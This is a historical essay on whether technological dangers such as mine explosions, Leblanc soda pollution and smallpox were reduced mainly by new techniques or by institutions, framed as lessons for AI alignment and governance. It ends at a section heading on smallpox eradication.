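# New technology or better institutions: how technological dangers have been reduced, and what AI requires

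## The question, and how to judge a case

People have made dangerous technologies safer in two broad ways. Scientists and engineers have invented techniques, such as a vaccine, a filter, or a harmless chemical that replaces a harmful one. Governments, courts and trade bodies have set up institutions that got people to use existing techniques or to stop doing something altogether. Most cases involve both, and historians disagree about which contributed more. The disagreement matters because a society that misjudges which one it lacks can lose decades. It may keep funding research while a workable remedy lies unused, or pass a law requiring firms to do something nobody knows how to do.

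The same question is central to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers think that nobody yet knows how to achieve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, for much more capable systems. They worry about AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a command line, and above all about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Others think the main gaps are in law, oversight and incentives. If alignment is unsolved, a strict inspectorate would enforce precautions that do not work, and the priorities are research and enough time to do it. If good safeguards already exist, more research will mostly produce more safeguards that firms in a hurry do not use. If no safeguard would be enough while companies and states race one another, they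 would need an agreement and verification, meaning a way to check that each party is complying without relying on its word.

### Techniques and institutions

A technique is a device, process or body of practical knowledge that does a physical or computational job. An institution is a lasting set of rules with people to apply them, such as a law, an inspectorate, a court, a treaty body, a guild or a market rule. Roughly, a technique works on matter or data, while an institution works on what people do. The distinction is not exact, since an inspector carries instruments and a vaccine needs somebody to keep the records.

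A harm can persist because nobody has invented a technique to prevent it. No law passed in 1800 could have given a coal miner a safe light. A harm can also persist because few people use an adequate technique that already exists, often because one person would have to pay for it and somebody else would benefit. A factory owner whose smoke drifts over the next town, for example, has little reason of his own to buy a filter. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it an externality. Finally, some harms persist because people's aims conflict. No technique would be enough to prevent these, because people would use any new device to continue the same conflict.

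These situations are easy to confuse, partly because institutions can act before the technique exists. A technology-forcing rule requires a result that existing techniques cannot deliver, or cannot deliver cheaply, so firms must invent new ones. Whoever writes such a rule is betting that firms can develop the missing technique.

### Weinberg's technological fix

The best-known argument for trying technique first came from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked how far people could get round social problems by turning them into technological ones. He used the term "technological fix" for a technique that reduces a social problem with little change in how people behave.

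Weinberg's reasoning was based on how many people have to make a decision. A social problem exists because many people, each acting alone, do something that harms the rest. Solving it means persuading many people and keeping them persuaded, whereas an engineering project needs only a few people to decide. Weinberg thought mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue the atomic bomb. His longer lecture of the same year, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, adds that engineers can tell when they have finished, since a hydrogen bomb either goes off or doesn't, but nobody can say when a city has been renewed.

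Weinberg's neatest example was contraception. The pill works only if a woman takes it every day, while an intra-uterine device requires only one decision. He borrowed another example from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who argued that a safer car would cut road deaths sooner than a campaign to make people drive carefully. Weinberg also claimed that mass production had done more to reduce poverty than redistribution, though he granted that this fix had taken a hundred years. He thought the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religious teaching, since it left even selfish leaders with no rational alternative. A more fanciful example he mentioned was free air conditioners for Black families in Watts, the Los Angeles district where riots had broken out in the summer heat of 1965.

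In the example closest to his own work, Weinberg proposed using nuclear heat to distil seawater rather than teaching Californians to use less water. He put the theoretical minimum energy cost at about half a cent per thousand gallons, while cities such as Los Angeles paid 20 to 25 cents for the same amount of water. He had "little doubt" that huge plants would stand on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but they were never built on that scale. This is a problem for his argument, because he had said that the feasibility of such devices was relatively easy to assess.

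Weinberg acknowledged that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning stable only until something disturbs them, and that they often replace one social problem with another. Putting one into effect still takes social action. He ended by agreeing with his opponents that technology would never replace social engineering, and claimed only that it gives the social engineer more options and more time. This claim is much smaller than his title suggests, and easier to defend.

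In *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), the historian Sean Johnston traces how the phrase caught on. He writes that Weinberg's idea took shape two days after the Watts riots ended, when Weinberg wrote to a White House science adviser proposing to air-condition slum dwellings. Within the week Weinberg had priced the scheme at $40 million for some 150,000 homes. He admitted that he had first given his talk on the subject partly in jest, but he promoted the text heavily and seven periodicals reprinted it. The underlying idea was older. Nader wrote back that the automatic railway coupler, the stair rail and the machine guard were all fixes of this kind, and American technocrats had been using similar examples since the 1920s.

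Critics doubted that technology could fix harder social problems. Johnston relates that the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted safer cars and the polio vaccine as sensible fixes, because these fit values that people already hold, but saw no reason to think poverty was as tractable. Richard Meier, a chemist turned planner who had proposed technological answers to social problems a decade before Weinberg, warned that big nuclear-industrial complexes would fail because of problems with law, customs, training and management. Johnston (2020), in *The Future for Fixing*, adds that promoters of a fix typically name the people it will benefit and neglect those it may harm. Weinberg usually answered that social fixes have side effects too, and go wrong more often. His later career complicates that reply. He lost his post in 1973 after publicly criticising reactor safety, and later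 proposed grouping safer reactors in guarded parks far from cities, under the care of a permanent "nuclear priesthood", which would itself be a demanding institution.

### Hardin's problems with no technical solution

Garrett Hardin, a biologist, argued nearly the reverse in "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in December 1968. He claimed that a whole class of problems has no technical solution, which he defined as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences and little or no change in human values or morality. This definition is very close to Weinberg's fix.

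His model was a pasture open to all. Suppose a hundred herdsmen share a pasture that is already full. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps the whole gain from it but bears only about a hundredth of the damage from overgrazing, which falls on everyone. He therefore comes out ahead by adding the cow. The other ninety-nine do too, and together they ruin the pasture. A better variety of grass would let the pasture support more cows before this happened, but each herdsman would still have the same incentive to add another. Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as a tax or a quota that the herdsmen impose on themselves.

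The two men used the same examples. Weinberg offered the hydrogen bomb as a fix for war and the intra-uterine device as a fix for population growth. Hardin's main subject was population, and he took the phrase "no technical solution" from two American science advisers, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who had used it in 1964 about the nuclear arms race.

Weinberg and Hardin disagreed about contraception partly because they had different couples in mind. A contraceptive device helps couples who want fewer children than they are having. Hardin was thinking of couples who want many, and a device gives them no reason to stop. Weinberg partly conceded this when he wrote that the device addresses only part of the problem where a man's standing depends on how many children he has. So the main question is whether the people who have to adopt a technique gain by adopting it. If the harmless way of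 using a pasture becomes cheaper for each herdsman than the harmful way, each has a reason to choose it and nobody needs to be coerced. An invention can therefore move a problem out of Hardin's "no technical solution" class, so each case has to be checked, and the answer can change over time.

### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

Forty years after Hardin, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University tried to work out which problems a technological fix can solve. Their essay "Three Rules for Technological Fixes", in *Nature*, compares vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both at length, but only vaccination has improved greatly and steadily.

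Their first rule is that the technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution. A vaccine does, because it deals with almost all the variables that matter. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, this is why American clinics vaccinate with great success inside a health system that the two men call "notoriously dysfunctional". A reading method accounts for much less of whether a child learns to read, which also depends on the teacher, the school and the child. A method that succeeds in one classroom may therefore do little in the next.

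The next rule is that people must be able to judge the effects by criteria that few of them dispute. When the benefit is plain, doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can all act on it without first agreeing on anything deeper. Vaccines have met opposition from the start, but their effectiveness is hard to dispute. No method of teaching reading has produced results that clear, and none has stayed dominant for long. Pielke points out in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that successful vaccination removes the disease from view, so a generation that has never seen polio has to take the benefit on trust.

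Their last rule is that research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccination already had such a core more than two centuries ago. It came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, well before anyone had a theory of immunity, and every later improvement could build on it. Education, by contrast, has what the slides for *The uneven evolution of human know how* call a "weak core". Good practice in education needs skill and dedication, and tight routines often make it worse.

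Sarewitz and Nelson still allow for research on problems that fail the rules, but they say its backers should present it as a search for basic knowledge that can succeed only in the long run and has a real chance of failing. Know-how that is not built into a device has to spread through training, incentives, organisations and public policy, which makes progress far harder. The rules therefore also offer a way to judge how much a technique will depend on the institutions around it.

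Applying the rules still takes judgment, though. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, notes that the essay goes on to climate change and favours research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-emission energy. The rule about cause and effect supports that preference, since a capture machine removes the gas that does the harm. But the rule about an existing core seems to favour wind turbines and solar panels, which firms were already selling in 2008, when air capture had hardly left the laboratory.

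### Four questions

Together, these arguments suggest four questions to ask about any case, whether it concerns factory pollution, infectious disease, the ozone layer, climate change, nuclear weapons or AI.

1. Did an adequate technique exist when people recognised the harm?
2. What changed just before the harm fell?
3. Would the institution have worked without the technique?
4. Would the technique have spread without the institution?

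A technique is "adequate" only if it works at the scale of the problem and at a price somebody would pay. By a looser standard, almost every technique existed early in some laboratory. Answering the question about timing requires a dated series of deaths or emissions. A change that came before the harm fell did not necessarily cause the fall, but one that came afterward can hardly have caused it, unless people acted in anticipation of the change. The last two questions concern things that did not happen. The best evidence comes from places or periods that had the technique without the institution, or the institution without the technique. If a case offers neither comparison, the answer will be partly a matter of judgment.

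### A worked example: the miner's safety lamp

The coalfield of Northumberland and Durham, in north-east England, is a useful case for testing the questions because it had safety lamps for more than thirty years before it had a government inspector.

Coal seams give off firedamp, which is mostly methane, and early miners worked by candlelight. Major explosions alone killed 558 people in the two counties between 1786 and 1815, according to a count that the Pitt Rivers Museum cites. James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, describes a steep rise in such deaths at the start of the nineteenth century. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling Colliery killed 92 men and boys. The following year local people formed a society for preventing accidents in coal mines. According to the National Coal Mining Museum's *Voices in the Coalshed*, the society concluded that the remedy would have to come from science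 and that the chemist Humphry Davy was the man to find it. The society was an institution of a sort, though a private and voluntary one, and it set out to find the missing technique.

Davy designed his lamp between October and December 1815. It surrounds the flame with a chimney of fine wire gauze. Light gets out through the holes, but the metal absorbs so much heat that the flame cannot ignite the gas outside. The flame also changes colour when firedamp is present, which serves as a warning. The lamp passed a test at Hebburn Colliery in January 1816 and, according to the Royal Institution, quickly went into production. George Stephenson, the future railway engineer, designed a different safety lamp at almost the same time.

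Deaths did not fall after the lamp was introduced. A House of Commons select committee reportedly found in 1835 that explosions and similar accidents had killed 447 people in the two counties in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it, an increase of 20 per cent. John Buddle, a leading colliery manager in the district, told a House of Lords committee in 1829 that the loss of life had been "nearly about the same" over the past 34 years, scarcely half of them with the lamp. He nevertheless credited the lamp with making explosions less common than they would have been without it (*Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*).

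Buddle's explanation was that the lamp had let owners work mines they could not otherwise have worked. If so, the lamp made each hour in a given pit safer, and owners used that added safety to mine gassier seams. The Royal Institution, where Davy had made his name, describes the same outcome more favorably, saying that deaths per million tons of coal fell "enormously" while output rose.

The committee's totals allow a rough check on that. For deaths per ton to have fallen, output had to grow by more than 20 per cent between the two periods, which is easy to believe of a coalfield that was opening new pits. For the rate to have halved, output had to grow to about 2.4 times its earlier level, which is much harder to believe over 18 years. Deaths per ton also partly reflects productivity, which is the owner's concern. It can fall because each man digs more coal, even if his chance of dying that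 year stays the same.

Other explanations concern faults in the lamp. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, describes gauze that rusted in the damp and could overheat in high concentrations of methane. Stephenson's design became unsafe if its glass broke, and both lamps gave poor light. The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety* reports that in 1866 a journalist who had gone down several pits thought bad light was indirectly causing many deaths.

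A third line of explanation blamed bad air and those responsible for it. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions*, an old report, attributed 70 per cent of deaths in coal mines to the gas left by an explosion rather than the blast. A lamp cannot help a man who survives the blast but cannot breathe. Good ventilation carries firedamp away before it can ignite and helps to clear the air after an explosion, and mine owners already knew how to provide a fair amount of it. After an explosion at the St Hilda pit in 1839, a committee of local gentlemen spent three years studying the causes of such accidents, and The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines* praised its care in 1843. Hansard records that two years later 3,000 Durham colliers petitioned Parliament, blaming bad ventilation for the fatal accidents. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia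 and so a weak authority, a select committee concluded in 1852 that owners had neglected ventilation because they relied too much on the lamp. If the committee was right, the lamp did some harm by making a better precaution seem unnecessary.

The death figures cannot show which of these explanations matters most, or even that the mines became more dangerous. The gap between the two periods is 91 deaths, one fewer than died at Felling. If a single explosion that killed about 46 people had come before the lamp instead of after it, the totals would have been nearly equal, and moving one as deadly as Felling would have reversed the gap. The count before 1815 is also probably too low, which would make the lamp look worse than it was. Holmes, in *A treatise on the coal mines of Durham and Northumberland*, lists disasters that killed 39 people in 1799 and 33 and 38 in 1805, then says that more detailed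 particulars exist only for later years. The figures do rule out the simple story that Davy's invention ended the heavy loss of life. They don't show how many people would have died if owners had sunk the same deep, gassy pits and lit them with candles, though without the lamp many of those pits might never have opened.

Parliament passed the first coal mine inspection law in 1850. It gave government inspectors the right to enter mines and required owners to report fatal accidents. At first there were four inspectors for the whole country. An act in 1855 added general safety rules, including one on adequate ventilation. The effect was not quick, and in 1866 *The Engineer* still put colliery deaths in Britain at about 1,000 a year. That number covers every coalfield and every kind of accident, so it is not direct evidence about explosions in the north-east.

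When people recognised the dangers of coal mining, adequate techniques largely existed for ventilation and escape, but not for lighting. Before 1815, a miner in a gassy seam had no light that was both safe and practical. Many pits had a single shaft with a partition down the middle to separate fresh air from foul, and an explosion that broke the partition could suffocate everyone below. Sinking a second shaft took money but no new invention. Parliament made second shafts compulsory after 204 men and boys died at Hartley Colliery in 1862, trapped when a broken engine beam blocked their only way out.

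The total harm did not visibly fall in the 18 years after the lamp was introduced, so the lamp was not sufficient by itself. Without the lamp, an inspector in 1810 could still have insisted on better air and a second shaft, which might have saved a great many lives. But he would have had to close the gassiest workings, because he could not have made them safe to light. Inspectors and committees are also not reliable judges of technique. The committee of 1852 recommended driving air through mines with steam jets and advised against fans, which later became the standard method.

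The lamp spread without a law, because owners gained by it. But their preferences shaped how it spread. The pitmen liked Stephenson's lamp for its brighter light, while the owners preferred Davy's, which was simpler and cheaper to make. It also spread unevenly. Around 1860 an inspector named Morton, investigating an explosion in the Silkstone seam, found boys carrying candles close to the abandoned workings where men were using locked Davy lamps. The owners banned naked lights from the seam only after that.

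## Guilds, town courts and chemical works

Some people argue that asking today's institutions to handle AI is like asking pre-industrial guilds to handle industrial pollution. A guild was an association of a town's masters in one trade, such as tanning or dyeing, and it controlled who could practise that trade. The comparison can mean at least three things.

Perhaps guilds would have failed because nobody in their day knew how to clean the gas from a chemical works. Perhaps they were the wrong kind of institution, since the polluting trades ran them and each covered only one town. Or perhaps their members could not have foreseen a chemical industry, and so could not have written rules for one. In that case, the most anyone could have done was notice the harm early and respond quickly.

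The early soda industry is a good test of all three. It was one of the first to damage the countryside for miles around, and France and Britain tried different remedies.

### Before the factories

People with a complaint about smoke or stench usually went to a town court or, in France, to the police, whose duties then also included food supplies, building heights and public health. Guilds were not the main regulators of pollution, and their rules mostly covered training, admission to the trade and the quality of goods.

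In medieval London a householder could bring a complaint about a neighbour's cesspit, gutter or smoky forge before the assize of nuisance, a court of the mayor and aldermen. The court suited disputes between two neighbours but was little use against coal smoke, which came from many sources. In 1307 Edward I forbade lime-burners in Southwark to use sea coal, but Londoners went on burning coal for more than six centuries.

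The French police worked from a clearer principle. *Payer pour polluer* (Fressoz, 2013) quotes Prost de Royer, a former head of police in Lyon, who held that air belonged to everyone and that public health came before private profit. The police banned foul-smelling trades on such grounds. Lawyers treated smoke as an illegal servitude, meaning a burden that one property has no right to place on another. Under Paris custom, a householder might have the right to drain his water across a neighbour's land, but a tanner, dyer or soap-maker who later took over the house could not use that right.

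The usual remedy was to keep harmful workshops at a distance. *Moving Industrial Risks and Unhealthiness Away from the City* describes the old monarchy's elaborate rules for doing this, and finds that from about 1760 officials increasingly relied on plans to measure how far a workshop's harm reached. Moving a tannery downstream helped the people upstream but did not make the tannery any less foul.

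The evidence of how well the police did is indirect, and some of the best comes from their opponents. In 1804 Jean-Antoine Chaptal, a chemist and manufacturer, complained in a report written with the chemist Guyton de Morveau that nobody could prudently invest in such factories while a mere police magistrate could decide whether the owner prospered or was ruined. His complaint suggests that the police had real power over factory owners.

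### The French decree of 1810

The National Assembly abolished the guilds in 1791, after which anyone who paid for a licence could enter almost any trade. The old police rules survived, at least on paper, so the end of the guilds did not by itself leave factories free to pollute. In January 1810 a police commissioner in Rouen was dealing with new soda works whose acid gas burned plants and drove out choking workers. He asked whether the orders of the prefect, the central government's official in the district, released the mayor from enforcing the old regulations.

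Investment had also grown. France had only about a dozen sulphuric acid works in 1789, and more than forty opened during the Revolution and the Empire. The lead chamber used to make the acid took five tonnes of metal and cost about 30,000 francs, so ordering an owner to move was a serious matter. The Rouen prefect still moved four soda-makers to a heath outside the town. A forestry official then asked for condensers, because the trees began 100 metres from the furnaces. The prefect refused because, he argued, soda was profitable only when made quickly and in bulk, which ruled out closed vessels. Instead he had the four owners compensate the forest service and nearby farmers, with each owner's share based on output.

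The decree of 15 October 1810 extended a similar bargain to the whole country. A works in the most noxious class had to stand away from houses and needed a permit from the central government, after an inquiry in every commune within five kilometres. Once a works had its permit, neighbours could sue for damages but could not get it closed. The historian Le Roux (2011) says that the decree took industry out of the criminal law and left disputes to be settled with money. La Vie des idées' *Free Markets Free Polluters* describes a wider change after 1789, from protecting public health to protecting industry. Some owners were still refused permits or had their works closed, as Mieck (1981) discusses in *Die Anfänge der Umweltschutzgesetzgebung in Frankreich*. The decree covered only harm outside the works and, as Viet points out in *Hygiène intérieure et salubrité extérieure*, neglected the health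 of the workers inside.

Officials expected damages to drive invention. In 1823 soda-makers near Marseille complained that the civil courts were ruining them, and a government advisory board replied that an owner who kept paying heavy damages would have to find a way to condense his vapours. Owners around Marseille did pay heavily when they lost. Farmers, backed by lawyers and rich landowners, insisted on full expert reports, which the losing owner had to pay for. According to Fressoz, one report cost 2,993 francs and led to an award of 40 francs a year.

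The owners still did not condense the gas. Most expected any apparatus to let some gas through, which would leave them paying for both the apparatus and the lawsuits. The few who were willing did not want to take on the cost alone. Damages gave each owner a reason to want a solution, but not enough to be the first to try one.

The interior minister then gave them a year to condense the gas or close. His advisers had told him that condensation was probably impossible, so this was a technology-forcing rule. Two Paris chemists tried and failed. Rougier, a soda-maker at Septèmes, dug trenches 600 metres long in the limestone hills above his works, roofed them with stone, and ran water and gas through them. In May 1826 five experts declared that the system worked, and the judges who had been awarding damages began to rule for the owners.

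Condensation worked, but it was expensive. The trenches slowed the draught, which cut a works' output from eight batches a day to five or six, and each furnace needed at least two condensers at 15,000 francs apiece. Fressoz concludes that condensation was effective only where, and only for as long as, landowners were ready to sue. In 1827 France's highest appeal court began to stop civil courts from awarding damages for lost property value, which made pollution cheaper again.

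### What a soda works released

These works used a process that Nicolas Leblanc had invented in 1791 to make soda (sodium carbonate) from common salt. Makers of soap, glass, paper and textiles all needed soda. Workers first heated salt with sulphuric acid, which gave sodium sulphate and hydrogen chloride gas:

2NaCl + H₂SO₄ → Na₂SO₄ + 2HCl

They then heated the sulphate with coal and limestone to make a black ash, and washed the soda out with water. This left a foul-smelling sludge, mostly calcium sulphide, which people in the Lancashire town of Widnes called galligu. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *Galligu* gives the amount of sludge as about 1.75 tons for every ton of soda.

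The process reached Britain in 1814, and by the early 1820s people living near the works were complaining. The best description of the damage is a speech of May 1862, recorded in Hansard, by Lord Derby, a Lancashire landowner and former prime minister. He said that hardly a tree was standing within two or three miles of St Helens, that land there had lost £200,000 in value, and that cottagers who had paid their rent by selling fruit had lost their orchards. Half his property lay in manufacturing districts, and he was not attacking industry as such. He declined to start a "crusade against the smoke nuisance", which many people in Lancashire regarded with indifference or even complacency.

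James Muspratt, one of the largest soda-makers, had tried to satisfy his neighbours by building a chimney 131 yards high. The gas then travelled further, harmed more distant landowners and was harder to trace.

### Why suing failed

Landowners won one clear victory. In 1851 a Mr Legh, who had lost most of his timber, claimed £17,000 from Muspratt. Muspratt settled for £2,000 and costs, and promised to pull down his works, which he did. By Derby's account the hedges and young trees began to recover at once. But by then many other soda-makers had set up in St Helens, a few miles upwind.

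A claimant had to prove how much damage he had suffered and which works had caused it. Derby told of a small farmer whose loss was so obvious that a manufacturer paid him £40 or £50 a year without being asked. The next owner of the works stopped paying, said that another works stood within fifty yards of his, and told the farmer to prove which was to blame. Even landowners who won their cases gained little. In 1846 Sir John Gerard sued for £6,000, recovered £2,000 and spent £900 on the case. The trade was so profitable that owners paid the damages and kept operating.

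Criminal prosecution was no better. A case against a chemical works near Manchester lasted three days, involved at least 48 witnesses and cost the two sides a total of £6,000. The prosecutors won, but the nuisance continued while the owner prepared to ask for a new trial. He finally had to stop because his lease prohibited the buildings he had put up.

Courts could also change the rules on liability. *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* (Hawes, 1995) describes a January 1863 judgment against a copper-smelting firm. The county court judge held that a farmer could recover his whole loss from any one polluter, even if fifty had contributed, and leave that firm to pursue the rest. Higher courts later overturned this principle, but while it stood it gave manufacturers a strong reason to accept special regulation. Hawes thinks this helps to explain why the soda-makers were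 so cooperative in 1863.

### Gossage's tower

William Gossage made soda in Worcestershire in the 1830s. Grace's Guide relates that he filled a derelict windmill with gorse and brushwood, let in hydrogen chloride gas and water at the top, and found little or no gas at the bottom. He then replaced the brushwood with a deep bed of coke in a tall tower, and had his invention ready by 1836. Water trickles down over the coke, so the gas passes over a very large wet surface. The gas dissolves readily, and Derby says water can absorb 480 times its own volume of it. Hydrochloric acid runs out at the bottom.

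So Britain had an adequate technique for 27 years before Parliament required anyone to use it. Manufacturers did not ignore it, but they stopped well short of what the tower could do. According to figures Derby later gave the Lords, also in Hansard, soda works in the mid-1860s produced about 3,325 tons of the gas a week and may already have been condensing about 70 per cent of it before the Act.

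Owners let the gas escape partly for financial reasons. Many had no buyer for so much weak acid, and they would probably never be held responsible for releasing the gas. But many also didn't know how much they were releasing. Robert Angus Smith, the chemist who became the first inspector, found that few owners knew how to condense the gas thoroughly or measure what escaped. Some who thought themselves blameless were surprised to learn that they were releasing several times the legal limit. One large owner wrote to him that he had been paying £150 a year in damages, and that the alterations needed to comply had cost £300, so he could have saved money by complying years earlier. This is only one letter, but it suggests that the problem was partly a lack of measurement.

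### The Alkali Act of 1863

Derby got his select committee, which the magazine *Punch* called "Derby's Smells Committee". Gossage told the committee about his tower, and the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* treats the tower as the basis of the Act that followed. The Act required soda works to condense at least 95 per cent of their hydrogen chloride. Hawes notes that manufacturers had agreed on that figure with Derby before the committee met.

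The bill set the required result and let each owner choose the method. The government's spokesman, Lord Stanley of Alderley, stressed that the makers had promised to help if the law dealt with their trade separately from any other (Hansard). The committee wanted inspectors to be able to enter at any hour, because the gas could be invisible and works that condensed it by day sometimes let it escape through carelessness. The draft set a fine of £50 for a first offence, and after that £20, or £2 for each day the offence continued. Derby supported the bill, but he thought many owners would sooner pay £2 a day than buy machinery, and that gas would escape as soon as an inspector stopped watching.

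He was too pessimistic, at least at first. Smith's inspections began in March 1864. By February 1865 every soda works was meeting the limit, and the average escape was 1.28 per cent. The weight of gas escaping each week had fallen from about 1,000 tons to 43. Derby told the Lords that the fall was from 4,000 tons to 43, but the 4,000 tons was liquid acid and the 43 was gas. The 1,000-ton figure is only an estimate, since nobody had measured the total before the Act, though Smith considered it moderate. If he was roughly right, the works cut emissions by about 96 per cent in a year, using a technique nearly thirty years old.

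Smith preferred persuasion to prosecution, but he went to court when firms fell short. The first two prosecutions were both against works in St Helens.

The success did not last, because a percentage limit does not cap total emissions. By 1874 there were 130 or 140 works, compared with 64 in Smith's first list. Lord Walsingham, who introduced an amending bill that year, said that an escape of 1 per cent might now do more harm than 5 per cent had done before. Lord Ravensworth called the 1863 Act "practically a dead letter" (Hansard). Ravensworth's claim is hard to reconcile with Smith's figures, but Walsingham explained how good averages might have hidden serious damage. He said a works could release a great deal of gas in one hour, ruin a crop overnight, and still average under 5 per cent for the day.

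The bill therefore added a limit of a fifth of a grain of acid per cubic foot of chimney gas, which would catch such bursts. The *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* later kept both tests, and now gives the limit as 0.46 gram per cubic metre, the metric equivalent. Even with this limit, total emissions could grow, because each new works could release as much as the existing ones.

For other noxious gases, the 1874 Act set no numerical standard. Owners had to use the "best practicable means" to prevent the gases from escaping, a phrase already familiar from general nuisance law. Such a duty becomes stricter as techniques improve, without a new Act. But somebody has to judge what is practicable, and an owner can always argue that a method is too expensive. Walsingham said that the earlier Act had covered only hydrogen chloride because nobody then had a sufficient method of condensing the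 others. Derby had said nearly the opposite in 1863, citing evidence from the chemist Lyon Playfair that sulphuric acid and alum works could also condense their fumes. Both may be partly right. Parliament began with the gas that was easiest to remove and whose producers had agreed to the law. Local associations in Lancashire and Cheshire were still unsatisfied after the 1874 Act and petitioned for another change (Hansard).

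### Acid in the brooks and sulphur in the heaps

Condensers turned acid gas into liquid acid, which the works then had to dispose of. In St Helens much of it went into the Sankey Brook, where it reacted with yellow liquid draining from the heaps of galligu to form hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas that smells of rotten eggs. Hawes reports that people could detect it up to eight miles from the stream. The Act had made this worse by increasing the supply of acid. In 1862 Derby had complained that some works were already poisoning the brooks with what they had kept out of the air.

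In January 1877 the St Helens manufacturers agreed to stop draining hydrochloric acid into the brook, but they kept the pledge only while they had a use for the acid. Hydrochloric acid yields chlorine, which is used to make bleaching powder, and textile and paper makers bought the powder in large quantities. David Gamble, the most prominent of the manufacturers, explained that so many firms were now using their acid for bleaching powder that they were willing to let the council compel them to stop. Then the price of the powder fell, and several old firms went bankrupt in the depression that followed. By 1880 the borough's inspectors found that the amount of acid in the brook had gradually returned to its former level.

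Galligu was a harder problem, because nobody had a good way to treat it. By the 1870s British works were producing close to 500,000 tons of it a year. It contained 15 to 20 per cent sulphur, which was worth recovering. Gossage patented a recovery method in 1837 and reputedly spent £22,000 trying to perfect it. Muspratt expected to spend £500 on the apparatus but spent about £5,000, and recovered less than a tenth of the sulphur. A process that Ludwig Mond patented in 1861 recovered about 40 per cent in practice but was too costly and unreliable for the inspectors to impose. A cheaper one from 1871 recovered less than a third. According to the Environmental Chemistry Group, the first really effective process came in 1888 and recovered 60 to 80 per cent.

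The inspectors were correspondingly weak. An 1881 Act required works to keep acid and alkali waste apart, but the heaps were decades old, and it was very difficult to tell which works the drainage came from. Smith wrote to the manufacturers in 1882 that sulphur recovery was urgent, got no satisfactory answer, and died before he could press the matter. By 1890 only two St Helens firms were using the new process.

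By then the Solvay process was driving the Leblanc works out of business. It makes soda from brine, limestone and ammonia. It needs no sulphuric acid, so it gives off no hydrogen chloride and leaves no sulphide sludge, though it has wastes of its own. Solvay soda won because it was cheaper. A third of the Leblanc works in St Helens had closed by the mid-1890s. Hawes thinks the decline of the old process was an important cause of the cleaner air there in the 1890s, and gives regulation less credit. That judgment covers all the fumes over a quarter of a century. The decline does not explain the sudden fall in hydrogen chloride in 1864, because the Leblanc industry was still growing then.

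### The guild comparison again

Lack of technology was part of the problem. In 1810 nobody had shown that a soda works could condense its hydrogen chloride in bulk. But the Marseille makers found a way once the minister threatened to close them, and Britain had Gossage's tower from 1836. After that, hydrogen chloride escaped over Lancashire mostly because soda works did not use the available technology or used it badly. For galligu, inventors spent half a century looking for a practical treatment without finding one, so guilds and inspectorates had no workable process to enforce.

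The view that guilds were the wrong kind of institution holds up best, though being local was not their main problem. Polluting trades did tend to capture local bodies. Derby said that the most influential members of local health boards were often the people producing the nuisance, and a soda-maker was mayor of St Helens for the borough's first five years. But the French police had also been local, and manufacturers feared them because the police did not depend on the trades they regulated. The decree of 1810 was national, and it protected the polluters. The alkali inspectors had some independence from the industry, a way of measuring its gas, and the consent of the manufacturers, who were giving up very little. Where compliance would have been expensive, as with sulphur waste, manufacturers no longer consented and the inspectors achieved much less.

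Recognising the harm took hardly any foresight. Neighbours in Rouen were complaining in 1809, almost as soon as the furnaces were lit, and the British complained for some forty years before Parliament acted. A guild that had not foreseen the chemical industry could still have seen the dead trees once it arrived. The delay did less lasting harm than it might have, because much of the damage from the gas was reversible, as the hedges around Muspratt's old works showed. The harm from the galligu was harder to reverse, and some of the waste is still in the ground.

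## Smallpox and city water

People who accept a vaccine protect themselves first, whereas soda-makers who condensed their gas were paying for cleaner air over other people's fields. This self-interest helps make infectious disease the strongest case for the view that new techniques matter most. Smallpox killed about three in ten of those who caught its severe form, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. The virus now exists only in laboratories, and no country had to end poverty or reform its government before eliminating it.

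### The case for the vaccine

In May 1796 Edward Jenner, a Gloucestershire doctor, took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Cowpox is a mild disease, and its virus is so similar to the smallpox virus that immunity to one protects against the other. The boy did not fall ill when Jenner later inoculated him with smallpox. Doctors had been giving people smallpox on purpose for decades, because an infection through the skin was usually mild. But that practice killed 1 or 2 per cent of patients, and the rest could infect their neighbours. Cowpox rarely killed anyone and could not start a smallpox outbreak.

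The vaccine meets all three of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for a good technological fix. It makes the body immune whatever the patient's housing, income or drinking water. Anyone can see whether it has worked, because a successful vaccination leaves a blister and then a scar, and the rash of smallpox is so distinctive that villagers could recognise a case from a picture. Later scientists grew vaccine on calves, dried it and designed a better needle, but the method was still recognisably Jenner's.

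Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. The virus infects only people, nobody carries it for life, and almost every case is visible. The World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, with far more money than it ever gave to smallpox, but abandoned the goal in 1969. Its techniques were inadequate because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide, and some malaria parasites to the main drug.

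### Why eradication took until 1980

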